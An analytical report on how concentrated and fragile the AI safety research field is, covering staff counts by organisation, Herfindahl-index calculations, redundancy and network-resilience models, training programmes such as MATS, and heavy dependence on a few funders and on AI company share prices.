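# Concentration and fragility in AI safety research: centres, funders, key people and institutional memory

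## What makes a research field fragile?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, but its boundaries are disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception, which covers any harm from AI, including accidents and misuse, with a narrower one mostly about catastrophes from future systems. The choice affects any measure of concentration, because fewer people in fewer places fall under the narrow definition. Much of the work concerns alignment. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

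The field began small. In 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. As late as 2014 those two institutes did nearly all the work, on a combined $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts. Its *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counted only organisations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and money and attention followed. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme, together spending perhaps $6.6 million. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley the same year.

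Safety teams at AI companies were tiny at first. AI Impacts put Google DeepMind's at the equivalent of three to four full-time researchers at the end of 2016, compared with seven research fellows at MIRI. The company teams then grew, independent non-profits joined them, and in November 2023 the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, as *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) recounts. The field is now far larger than in 2016, but it is still close-knit. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, funders and researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and often share offices, friends and homes.

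### Concentration and fragility

Concentration is the degree to which a field's people, money or output are limited to a few organisations, individuals or places. Fragility is how much work and knowledge a field loses when one of its parts fails. The two often go together, but a field can have one without the other. A field consisting of a single institute is as concentrated as possible, but it might last for generations if the institute has a large endowment and several people who can do each job. Twenty small groups in ten countries look dispersed, but they can all stop work in the same month if one donor funds them all.

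Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares. It runs from near 0 (many small holders) to 1 (a single holder). Suppose three groups employ 50%, 30% and 20% of a field's researchers. The index is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. One divided by the index gives the effective number, which is how many equal-sized holders would produce the same concentration. Here it is 1/0.38, or about 2.6, so the field is a little more concentrated than one with three equal groups. If the three shares were 80%, 10% and 10%, the index would be 0.66 and the effective number about 1.5. AI Impacts describes AI safety research in 2014 as split roughly evenly between MIRI and FHI, which gives an effective number of about two.

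The index depends on what one counts. If a single donor funds all three groups in the example, the index for sources of money is 1, whatever the index for staff. The index also doesn't measure whether one group could replace another. A group with 2% of the researchers adds almost nothing to it (0.02² is 0.0004), but that group may be the only one that knows how to run a particular kind of experiment.

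### What a field can lose

Lost funding is the easiest loss to repair, because another donor can pay the same salaries. The main danger is that the new money arrives after the staff have found other jobs. In 2017, AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff" because a round of academic grants that supported both FHI and many smaller projects would run out in 2018.

A host organisation is harder to replace. It employs the researchers and provides the building, so an institute with willing donors and staff can still close if its university ends the arrangement, as FHI did in 2024.

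Losing people is more complicated, because a researcher who leaves an organisation may stay in the field. By early 2017, several key researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and another non-profit to DeepMind and OpenAI. The field kept these researchers, though it may have lost the projects they left behind. The worst case is key-person dependence, where work stops or degrades if one particular person leaves.

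Software engineers measure this fragility by the bus factor (or truck factor), the smallest number of people whose loss would stall a project. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) estimates it for 133 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and associates low values with knowledge silos, where only particular people understand particular parts of the system. A laboratory with forty researchers can still have a bus factor of one if only one engineer knows how to keep its training system running.

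Some of that engineer's knowledge is tacit, meaning skill and judgement that people have not written down, or cannot. Institutional memory is broader. It is what an organisation or field knows and can still use about its past work, including failures and the reasons behind decisions. A published paper usually describes the design that worked but seldom explains why the team abandoned the three before it, so a later group may well spend a year on one of them. Other fields have lost working know-how in this way even though all the papers were still available.

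One kind of loss tends to cause others, and reversing the first doesn't necessarily undo the rest. When funding stops, people leave within months and take their unwritten knowledge with them. If the funding returns two years later, it can pay for new people, but they have to learn much of what was lost.

### Why spare copies stop helping

Redundancy protects a field by deliberately duplicating its parts, so that one can fail without the function being lost. It helps less if the copies can fail together. This can happen in a common shock, a single event that hits several apparently separate groups at once, such as a shared donor's bankruptcy or a law that shuts down a whole type of research.

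Suppose that n groups each hold some piece of know-how. In any year each group has a chance p of losing it for reasons of its own, and a common shock with chance c wipes it out everywhere. The field can lose the know-how in two ways: the shock strikes, or the shock does not strike and all n groups happen to lose it separately. Adding the two gives

P(loss) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With p = 0.10, the chance of losing the know-how within a year comes out as follows.

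| Groups holding it | No common shock | 1% chance of shock | 5% chance of shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

With a 5% chance of a shock, adding a second group cuts the risk from 14.5% to about 6%. A third lowers it by less than one percentage point, and a fourth by less than a tenth of a point. Adding more groups can't bring the risk below 5%, but halving the chance of the shock brings it down to about 3.5% with just two groups. Over ten years, a shock with a 5% yearly chance has about a 40% chance of striking at least once.

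Jones (2025) makes the same point about hardware in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center. Jones argues that redundancy cannot reduce the chance of failure below the chance that a common cause disables every unit, and that having more than two or three identical units usually adds little. Jones recommends using units that have different technologies and manufacturers and share no control, power or location.

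Reliability engineers measure the common part of the risk with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures caused by events that take down the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. In the 5% column of the table, the shock accounts for 5 of the 14.5 percentage points of risk that a lone group faces. That is about a third, which would indicate a badly separated system by engineering standards. In the 1% column the shock's share is about 9%, just inside the range for well-designed equipment.

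The 5% is an illustration, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure c for a research field. Still, AI safety looks more like the badly separated case. Transformer describes groups based in the same few cities and funded by a tight circle of donors, most of them connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. Shared ideas can also be a common cause of failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a risk of "epistemic monoculture". If ten groups build on an assumption that turns out to be false, discovering this is progress, but all ten programmes stall and the field may have no alternative under way.

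The formula also assumes that p stays constant as groups are added, but p may change. In *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article on nuclear security after the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make a site less secure. He gave three reasons: errors that affect all the guards at once, "social shirking" (each guard relies on the others) and overcompensation (people who feel safer take more risks). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of these reasons.

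Shirking is easy to imagine in research, where two laboratories might each assume that the other is keeping the old records. If that doubled each group's own yearly chance of loss to 20%, their combined risk would rise from 6% to 8.8%, still well below the 14.5% for one careful group. Each group's own risk would have to more than triple, to about 32%, before the second copy did net harm. The possibility of shirking is therefore a good reason to check that both copies exist, but only a weak argument against having two.

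### Hubs, and what the network picture leaves out

The formula treats all groups as equal. Real fields have hubs, which are people or institutes that many others work with, and losing a hub is presumably worse than losing a newcomer. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) measured how much worse by deleting nodes from two types of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one type, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had a few links and a small number had a great many.

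They measured damage by the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. When they deleted 5% of the nodes in the scale-free network at random, the average did not change, because a randomly chosen node nearly always has few links. When they deleted the 5% with the most links, the average doubled. After they had deleted about 18% of the nodes this way, the network broke into small, disconnected groups. The even network held together until about 28%, with no substantial difference between random and targeted deletions.

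Some real networks with hubs were even weaker. Albert and colleagues found that removing the best-connected 2.5% of nodes from a 6,209-node map of the Internet more than tripled the average distance between nodes, while removing 2.5% at random had no effect. Removing about 3% of nodes, again starting with the best connected, broke up the network.

A research field's collaboration network can stay largely connected after losing its most connected researchers. *Collaboration in computer science* (Franceschet, 2010) examines a network of 688,642 computer scientists, with a link between any two who had written a paper together. Chains of co-authors connected 85% of them in one large cluster. Removing the top 1%, roughly 7,000 people with at least 54 collaborators each, shrank the cluster only to 81%. It broke up only after the removal of about 15% of all authors, including people with as few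 as a dozen collaborators. The network is resilient because most pairs of researchers in the cluster are connected by more than one independent route.

Links between communities may be thinner than links within them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps the links between researchers who wrote 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with fairness, accountability and present harms. The best-connected 1% of researchers were on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and removing the top 100 researchers cut that share to zero. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the top 1% were still on about 53% of the paths, and removing the top 100 again cut their share to zero. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network,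 which supports a milder conclusion than Roytburg and Miller's view that the connections are extremely fragile. The data also exclude preprints and forum posts, where AI safety researchers publish much of their work.

All of these tests delete nodes from a fixed snapshot of a network, so they miss how people adapt to a loss. A student whose supervisor leaves, for example, can find another. *Tie Strength Distribution in Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2014) stresses that such networks grow continuously as new scientists join, and that many juniors drop out early. In one large physics dataset, 40% of authors published only one paper in their career. Some people who leave also return. *Myth* (2024), a study of the loss of core developers in open-source software, cites earlier work on 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Newcomers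 can also take over, and *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) found that those who did were often motivated by their own need for the software. Fewer people need a half-finished research agenda for their daily work, so this kind of rescue is less certain in AI safety.

Co-authorship networks can also understate a field's fragility. A link shows that two people wrote a paper together, but not what each of them knew, whom they trained or whose grant paid for the work. Two researchers can stay connected in the network after the one person who understood their method has gone. The tests also remove hubs in order of rank, while a common shock could remove several hubs from the same building at once.

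Only evidence from real losses can show which of these effects is stronger. Ordinary departures are poor evidence because people often leave fields that are already in decline. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, such as the sudden death of a leading scientist. The timing of such a death is unrelated to how the field was doing, so researchers can find the effect of the loss by comparing the field with similar ones whose leaders lived.

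## How concentrated is AI safety research today?

The effect of losing one research group depends partly on how many people work in the others, and nobody has published a reliable count for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had written about hiring, lists such a count as missing information. The fullest public figures are from McAleese (2025), *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimated that about 600 people did technical AI safety research, meaning research on AI systems themselves, and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Both figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job count as one person.

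McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the two groups at about 300 and 100. Part of the increase since then is probably due to better coverage, since the newer lists include organisations that the older ones missed. The totals also cover slightly different people. The 2022 estimate had a separate entry of about 80 for independent researchers, other academics and people in training programmes, and the 2025 table has no such entry.

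### Organisations

McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations for the 2025 lists, then visited their websites. McAleese guessed the FTE figures from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The technical list has 70 organisations, of which McAleese counts 67 as active, with a total of 604 FTEs. (The published table shows 66 active organisations, but their FTEs add up to the same total.) The five largest have 30% of the staff.

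| Organisation | Type | Technical FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | 50 | 8.3% |
| Anthropic | AI company | 40 | 6.6% |
| METR | Non-profit that tests AI models | 31 | 5.1% |
| Google DeepMind | AI company | 30 | 5.0% |
| Apart Research | Non-profit that runs research hackathons | 30 | 5.0% |

The Herfindahl index for all 66 organisations is 0.032, which gives an effective number of about 31 equal-sized organisations. The non-technical list is slightly more concentrated, with an effective number of about 25. Its five largest organisations have a third of the staff. The largest two are the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40.

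Most organisations specialise, however. McAleese assigns each one to a category, so one can repeat the calculation within a topic.

| Topic | Active organisations | FTEs | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 10 | 122 | 5.0 |
| Evaluations (testing what a model can and will do) | 3 | 100 | 2.6 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 3 | 8 | 2.1 |
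| AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it resisted oversight) | 2 | 11 | 1.2 |

These numbers overstate the concentration, because each organisation is counted in only one category. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count towards interpretability, although the company also works on other topics. Even so, losing Redwood Research would matter far more to a topic like AI control, where it has 10 of the 11 FTEs, than its 1.7% share of the whole field implies.

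Readers who knew particular organisations found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while the table gives it 10. The same researcher thought McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics and several Chinese institutes. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps only a quarter of its 25 non-technical FTEs did work relevant to the risks from advanced AI.

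A reader commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field discusses its work, pointed out that McAleese's revisions had consistently raised the estimates for past years. If that pattern continues, the current figures could be 50% to 100% too low. But the revisions are weaker evidence of undercounting than they seem, because McAleese had also changed the model. The new version assumes that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now, which inflates the estimates for early years even if the older lists were complete.

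If the table omits academics, the field is less concentrated than it appears. For example, if it leaves out 300 university researchers in 60 groups of five, adding them would raise the effective number from 31 to about 61.

### Staff at AI companies

Leaving out company staff would have the opposite effect. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of 373 full-time staff working on AI safety at four companies, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

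McAleese's figure for OpenAI is 15. Definitions probably explain much of the gap, since McAleese tried to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, while Olson counted safety-oriented roles, a looser category that may include policy and product staff. Changing only OpenAI's entry, from 15 to 200, cuts the effective number of technical organisations from 31 to 12. Adding the 300 hypothetical academics as well raises it to about 22.

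The share of safety researchers who work for the companies that build the most capable models depends on the same choice. McAleese lists 90 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, or 15% of the technical total. The share rises to 35% if OpenAI is counted as having 200, and to 42% if Olson's 373 replaces all the company figures. The true share for dedicated safety staff is probably nearer the upper end, because McAleese accepted that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind could be too low, and one reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

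Counting publications gives a similar figure. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers from selected AI companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025, crediting each institution with a fraction of a paper based on its share of the authors. On safety and reliability, the universities had the equivalent of 438 papers and the companies 255, or 37% of the total. The companies' share was lower, at 29%, across all research on generative AI. Their safety papers were mostly about alignment and about testing and evaluation, with much less on policy or risks that appear after a system is in use.

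Safety staff are also unevenly spread among the companies. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), which a contractor wrote after several weeks of mapping the field, reports that xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had almost no safety teams. Safe Superintelligence, a company started by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is harder to count. It has an estimated 50 employees and has published almost nothing. Counting them all as safety researchers would put the company level with the UK AI Security Institute at the top of McAleese's table, but other researchers can't build on its unpublished work.

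### Who writes the papers

The field looks much larger and more dispersed when measured by conference papers. The three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. It had separate categories for ethics and fairness, for general capabilities, and for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The boundary between AI safety and the last category is fuzzy, so a different prompt could have produced a noticeably different total.

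The growth is too large to be an artifact of the classification method. The conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 48 in 2022, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3% over the period.

Most of these papers have no visible connection to the organisations that people usually think of as the AI safety field. A second pass searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a connection. In 2019 the connected papers were 5 out of 9, too few for much of a comparison, and by 2026 they were 150 out of 954, or 16%. The method misses roughly one affiliation in ten, so the true share is probably a little higher.

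No single organisation leads many of the papers. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, led 48, the Montreal institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42, which together is about 6% of the total. Mila's figure is probably too high, because the standard for counting as a paper's lead was looser for non-commercial organisations. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies have authors on at most about 10% of the papers, far below the 37% in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. This is probably because the conference data include universities worldwide, while the other comparison covers a limited set of institutions. Acknowledgments are much more concentrated than authorship. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is acknowledged in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder in 10.

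Research is also spread unevenly across topics. Four topics account for 73% of the safety papers: interpretability (28%), alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Only nine papers in eight years were on AI control. This suggests that the thousands of researchers who publish at these conferences could not step in to take over work on control. It doesn't show that hardly anyone works on control, because conference papers leave out much of the field's work.

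### How the authors are connected

Roytburg and Miller also found far more authors than McAleese found staff. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors in their network. Of these authors, 9,634 had written only on safety, about sixteen times McAleese's technical headcount. But only 1,233 of those 9,634 had two or more papers in the collection, which is much closer to the number of FTEs.

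The network analysis covers the 4,564 safety and ethics authors with at least two papers. Among those who worked on only safety or only ethics, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same field. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, this rose to 90.7%. After five steps from one co-author to the next, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the two communities are further apart than expected by chance.

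It is less clear that the links depend on unusually few people. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but they were still on 86.4% when the labels were shuffled, the same pattern as for the top 1%. (The paper's abstract attributes the result to 5% of papers, but the results table gives it for authors.) The fields are also less separate than the 83.1% implies, because 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both.

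Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content rather than the authorship of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of all the papers, 95.4% fell into a category they call disengagement. They classed 59 of the other 163 as building a bridge between the fields and 32 as openly confrontational.

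A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, so "disengagement" need not mean a refusal to engage. A paper on a new interpretability technique, for example, may have no reason to mention it. The result is more useful as evidence about who could take over safety work after a loss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so ethics researchers could in principle continue some safety work, although very few of them have written about safety.

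### Two cities and a few training programmes

The dedicated organisations are much more concentrated by place than by employer. Nine of the ten largest on McAleese's technical list have their main offices in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and the tenth, Apart Research, has remote staff. Those nine have 43% of the FTEs, and adding four more Bay Area groups (OpenAI, FAR.AI, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI) brings the share to 51%. Counting the several smaller organisations on the list that are in the same two places would raise the share, but including the Chinese institutes missing from the list would lower it. Non-technical work is more spread out because policy staff have to be near governments, particularly in Washington and Brussels.

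McAleese's table also lists two of the field's shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), as separate organisations, with 18 and 10 FTEs. Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, also helped to found LISA, as Kidd mentioned on the podcast Into AI Safety. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describe one person who appeared in a senior position at four organisations, apparently because funders often become advisers to the groups they support. According to the notes, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups, so a problem there could interrupt work at many organisations that look independent on a list of employers.

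MATS is the largest programme for training new safety researchers, and it operates in the same two cities. The *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* programme was to place most fellows in Berkeley, with London as an alternative for those who could not get an American visa. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project under an established researcher. MATS has had more than 100 mentors, from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Redwood Research.

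MATS began in late 2021, and by mid-2026 more than 500 researchers had been through the programme, up from 446 at the start of the year. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If the same were true of all 500, about 400 alumni would work in the field, equal to more than a third of McAleese's total of 1,100. That total is older and probably too low, so the real share is likely smaller.

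The admissions process gives MATS a good deal of influence over who enters the field. About 2,200 people applied for around 120 places in the summer 2026 programme. Mentors had previously reviewed their own applicants, individually or in groups, but for this programme MATS introduced a central review (MATS, 2026). A language model rejected applicants who were clearly below a minimum standard and scored the rest against fixed criteria. Only the top 600 or so reached the mentors, who made the final choice. A central review is presumably fairer and saves mentors' time, but a mistaken criterion now affects every applicant.

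Getting into MATS matters partly because employers rely on people they trust. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that applicants need references from trusted people as well as technical skill and a finished piece of research. An alumni survey also suggests that connections and references matter: of the 123 alumni who responded, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Participation was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to respond.

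MATS is far from the only route, though. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. MATS now runs three programmes a year, and if each has about 120 fellows, it accounts for roughly 15% to 18% of that total. New programmes keep appearing. Larkin (2026) added three to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* in early November, including a residency at Anthropic and a fellowship for senior security professionals.

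The programmes may be less varied than their number suggests, because they all need experienced researchers as mentors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that such people are hard to find and that organisations respond by hiring juniors who need little supervision. Two fellowships with separate staff and funding can still depend on the same few dozen mentors.

### Has growth reduced concentration?

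The field has clearly become less concentrated by number of organisations. Even the lower estimate of 12 equal-sized technical organisations is six times the figure of about two for the whole field in 2014. Of the 66 active organisations in McAleese's table, 43 began in 2022 or later, and they have 60% of the FTEs. McAleese also lists the end of FHI, of MIRI's technical research and of an alignment group at New York University, all in 2024, yet the total continued to rise.

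Recent growth, however, may be increasing concentration. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while FAR.AI and MATS were doubling. In McAleese's model, the technical field as a whole grows by 21% a year. If Anthropic's full count of 40 FTEs tripled in a year while everyone else grew at 21%, the company's share would rise from under 7% to 15%. A few years of such growth would undo much of the effect of the new organisations. As OpenAI's case shows, one very large employer is enough to lower the effective number sharply.

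The new organisations are also less independent of the old ones than they may appear. MATS alumni have started more than 30 organisations and research teams, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, which works on interpretability. Many of these founders learned the work from researchers at the established centres. The new organisations have made the field better able to survive the closure of any one employer, but they have done less to protect it from shocks that affect many organisations at once, such as a change in American visa rules or the withdrawal of the main funder.

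The more narrowly the field is defined, the less evident its growth is. *PSA*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A reply partly disagreed, putting the number of people who do "direct alignment work" of any kind at a few hundred. Thousands of conference authors have joined the broader field since 2019, but it is much harder to tell how many of them could take over from someone doing direct alignment work.

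## Who pays for the field, and what happens if a main funder stops?

Non-profit AI safety groups depend mainly on grants, and most of the grant money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked its chief executive, Alexander Berger, whether groups like Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, and he said they clearly would not. His answer is believable given the size of the grants, although a funder has an interest in giving it. Coefficient gave Redwood about $36 million in November 2025, more than the field's third-largest funder gave to all its grantees that year.

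### The funders and their shares

This table's figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated on 1 November. Manifund is a platform where donors fund projects in public, and it is one of the funders on its own list. The middle columns show how the Herfindahl index for 2025 is calculated.

| Funder | 2025 ($M) | Share | Share squared | 2026 forecast ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
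| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 0.5218 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 0.0112 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 6.2% | 0.0038 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 0.0028 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 2.6% | 0.0007 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 0.0003 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 0.0001 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and its successor | 1.2 | 0.2% | 0.0000 | 4 |
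| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | – | – | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | – | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | – | – | 45 |
| BlueDot Impact | about 0 | – | – | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | – | 10 |
| Total | 566 | 100% | 0.54 | 1,852 |

The squares of the funders' shares add up to 0.54, and 1/0.54 gives an effective number of about 1.8 funders. Coefficient alone accounts for 0.52 of that sum, so the sum would hardly change if the other seven funders merged or split.

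The same calculation on the 2026 forecasts gives an index of 0.33 and an effective number of 3.0. A little over half of the improvement depends on the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation, the effective number would be 2.4. The foundation said in June that it was finalising AI grants, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of them.

Forecasts like these can change a lot within months. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, posted on LessWrong in the summer, used about $350 million for Longview in 2026. It got that figure by taking the growth in a total on Longview's website over the first half of the year and doubling it. The later version uses $200 million, a target from Longview's hiring materials. With the summer figures, the index for 2026 was 0.38 and the effective number of funders was about 2.6.

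### How far to trust the figures

Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses, and its footnotes show that the totals depend heavily on which funds are counted. Coefficient's $409 million combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. Counting only the AI fund lowers the index for 2025 to 0.48 and raises the effective number to 2.1. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is also an allocation to catastrophic risks in general.

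There are also errors in the other direction, because Coefficient's public database omits some of its AI grants. The largest known omission is a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026. Adding the known omissions to the database gives roughly $530 million for 2026 so far. If Coefficient gave no more than that while everyone else met their forecasts, the effective number would be about 4.7 instead of 3.0. The database lags, so $530 million is a minimum for Coefficient's giving, but the gap between 4.7 and 3.0 shows how uncertain the 2026 figure is.

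Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, so its share in the table represents money it influences, which may come from many donors. The amount is also uncertain. In its review of the year, Longview reported directing over $50 million in 2025, including nuclear work, but a staff member later gave a figure of over $60 million for AI alone.

Astralis has no 2025 entry, although it gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $20 million of that fell in 2025, the effective number for the year would be 2.0. One funder remains dominant under each of these corrections to the 2025 figures.

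The table also leaves out what companies and governments spend on their own researchers. If the 373 company staff in Olson's count each cost roughly $600,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be about $224 million. Adding that to the 2025 total would reduce Coefficient's share from 72% to about 52%. But a company's payroll does not protect a non-profit that loses its grant, unless the company hires the non-profit's staff, so the table's narrower count is more useful for assessing what happens when a funder stops.

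### Whose fortunes stand behind the funders

Some of the funders in the table share donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was SFF's only funder until 2026, when Moskovitz joined him and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. Both also contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new system for pooling donors' money and grant evaluations. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses and now makes small grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 for three years.

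Adjusting for this overlap lowers the effective number for 2026 only from 3.0 to 2.9, because the shared donors' contributions are small compared with Coefficient's own budget. The adjustment moves about $34 million of Moskovitz's money from SFF and Lightcone to Coefficient's row and combines Tallinn's two contributions.

Funders' shared dependence on the value of AI companies is more serious. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Macroscopic's predecessor also invested. *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026), a reference entry on the funder, lists investments in that round and the next one, which was led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

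A donor's 2021 investment in Anthropic doesn't prove that their grants depend on those shares today. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Since October 2026, the default for Coefficient and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, has been to donate any equity they acquire in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

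Roughly 22% to 78% of the funding forecast for 2026 could be exposed to a crash in AI shares. The lower figure covers the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's contributions. The higher figure adds Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune comes mostly from Facebook. Its parent company, Meta, is a large AI developer, so a crash would probably shrink their fortune too. A foundation with diversified savings can keep paying through a crash, though, and the published figures don't show how diversified these donors are.

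The exposure is likely to grow because Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and the company and its employees have committed large amounts of its stock to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued these commitments at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November, down from an estimate of $156 billion four days earlier. A $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expected to give in 2026.

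Much of this money will go to other causes, such as food banks and malaria. But if donors spent a tenth of it each year and gave a tenth of that to AI safety, the field would receive another $1.4 billion a year, more than Coefficient's forecast for 2026. The Herfindahl index would improve greatly because the money would come from several foundations and hundreds of employees, yet about as much money as the index now attributes to the main funder would depend on a single share price.

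None of this money is guaranteed to arrive, either. Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the founders can't sell for up to a year. Employees' gifts may also stay in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on.

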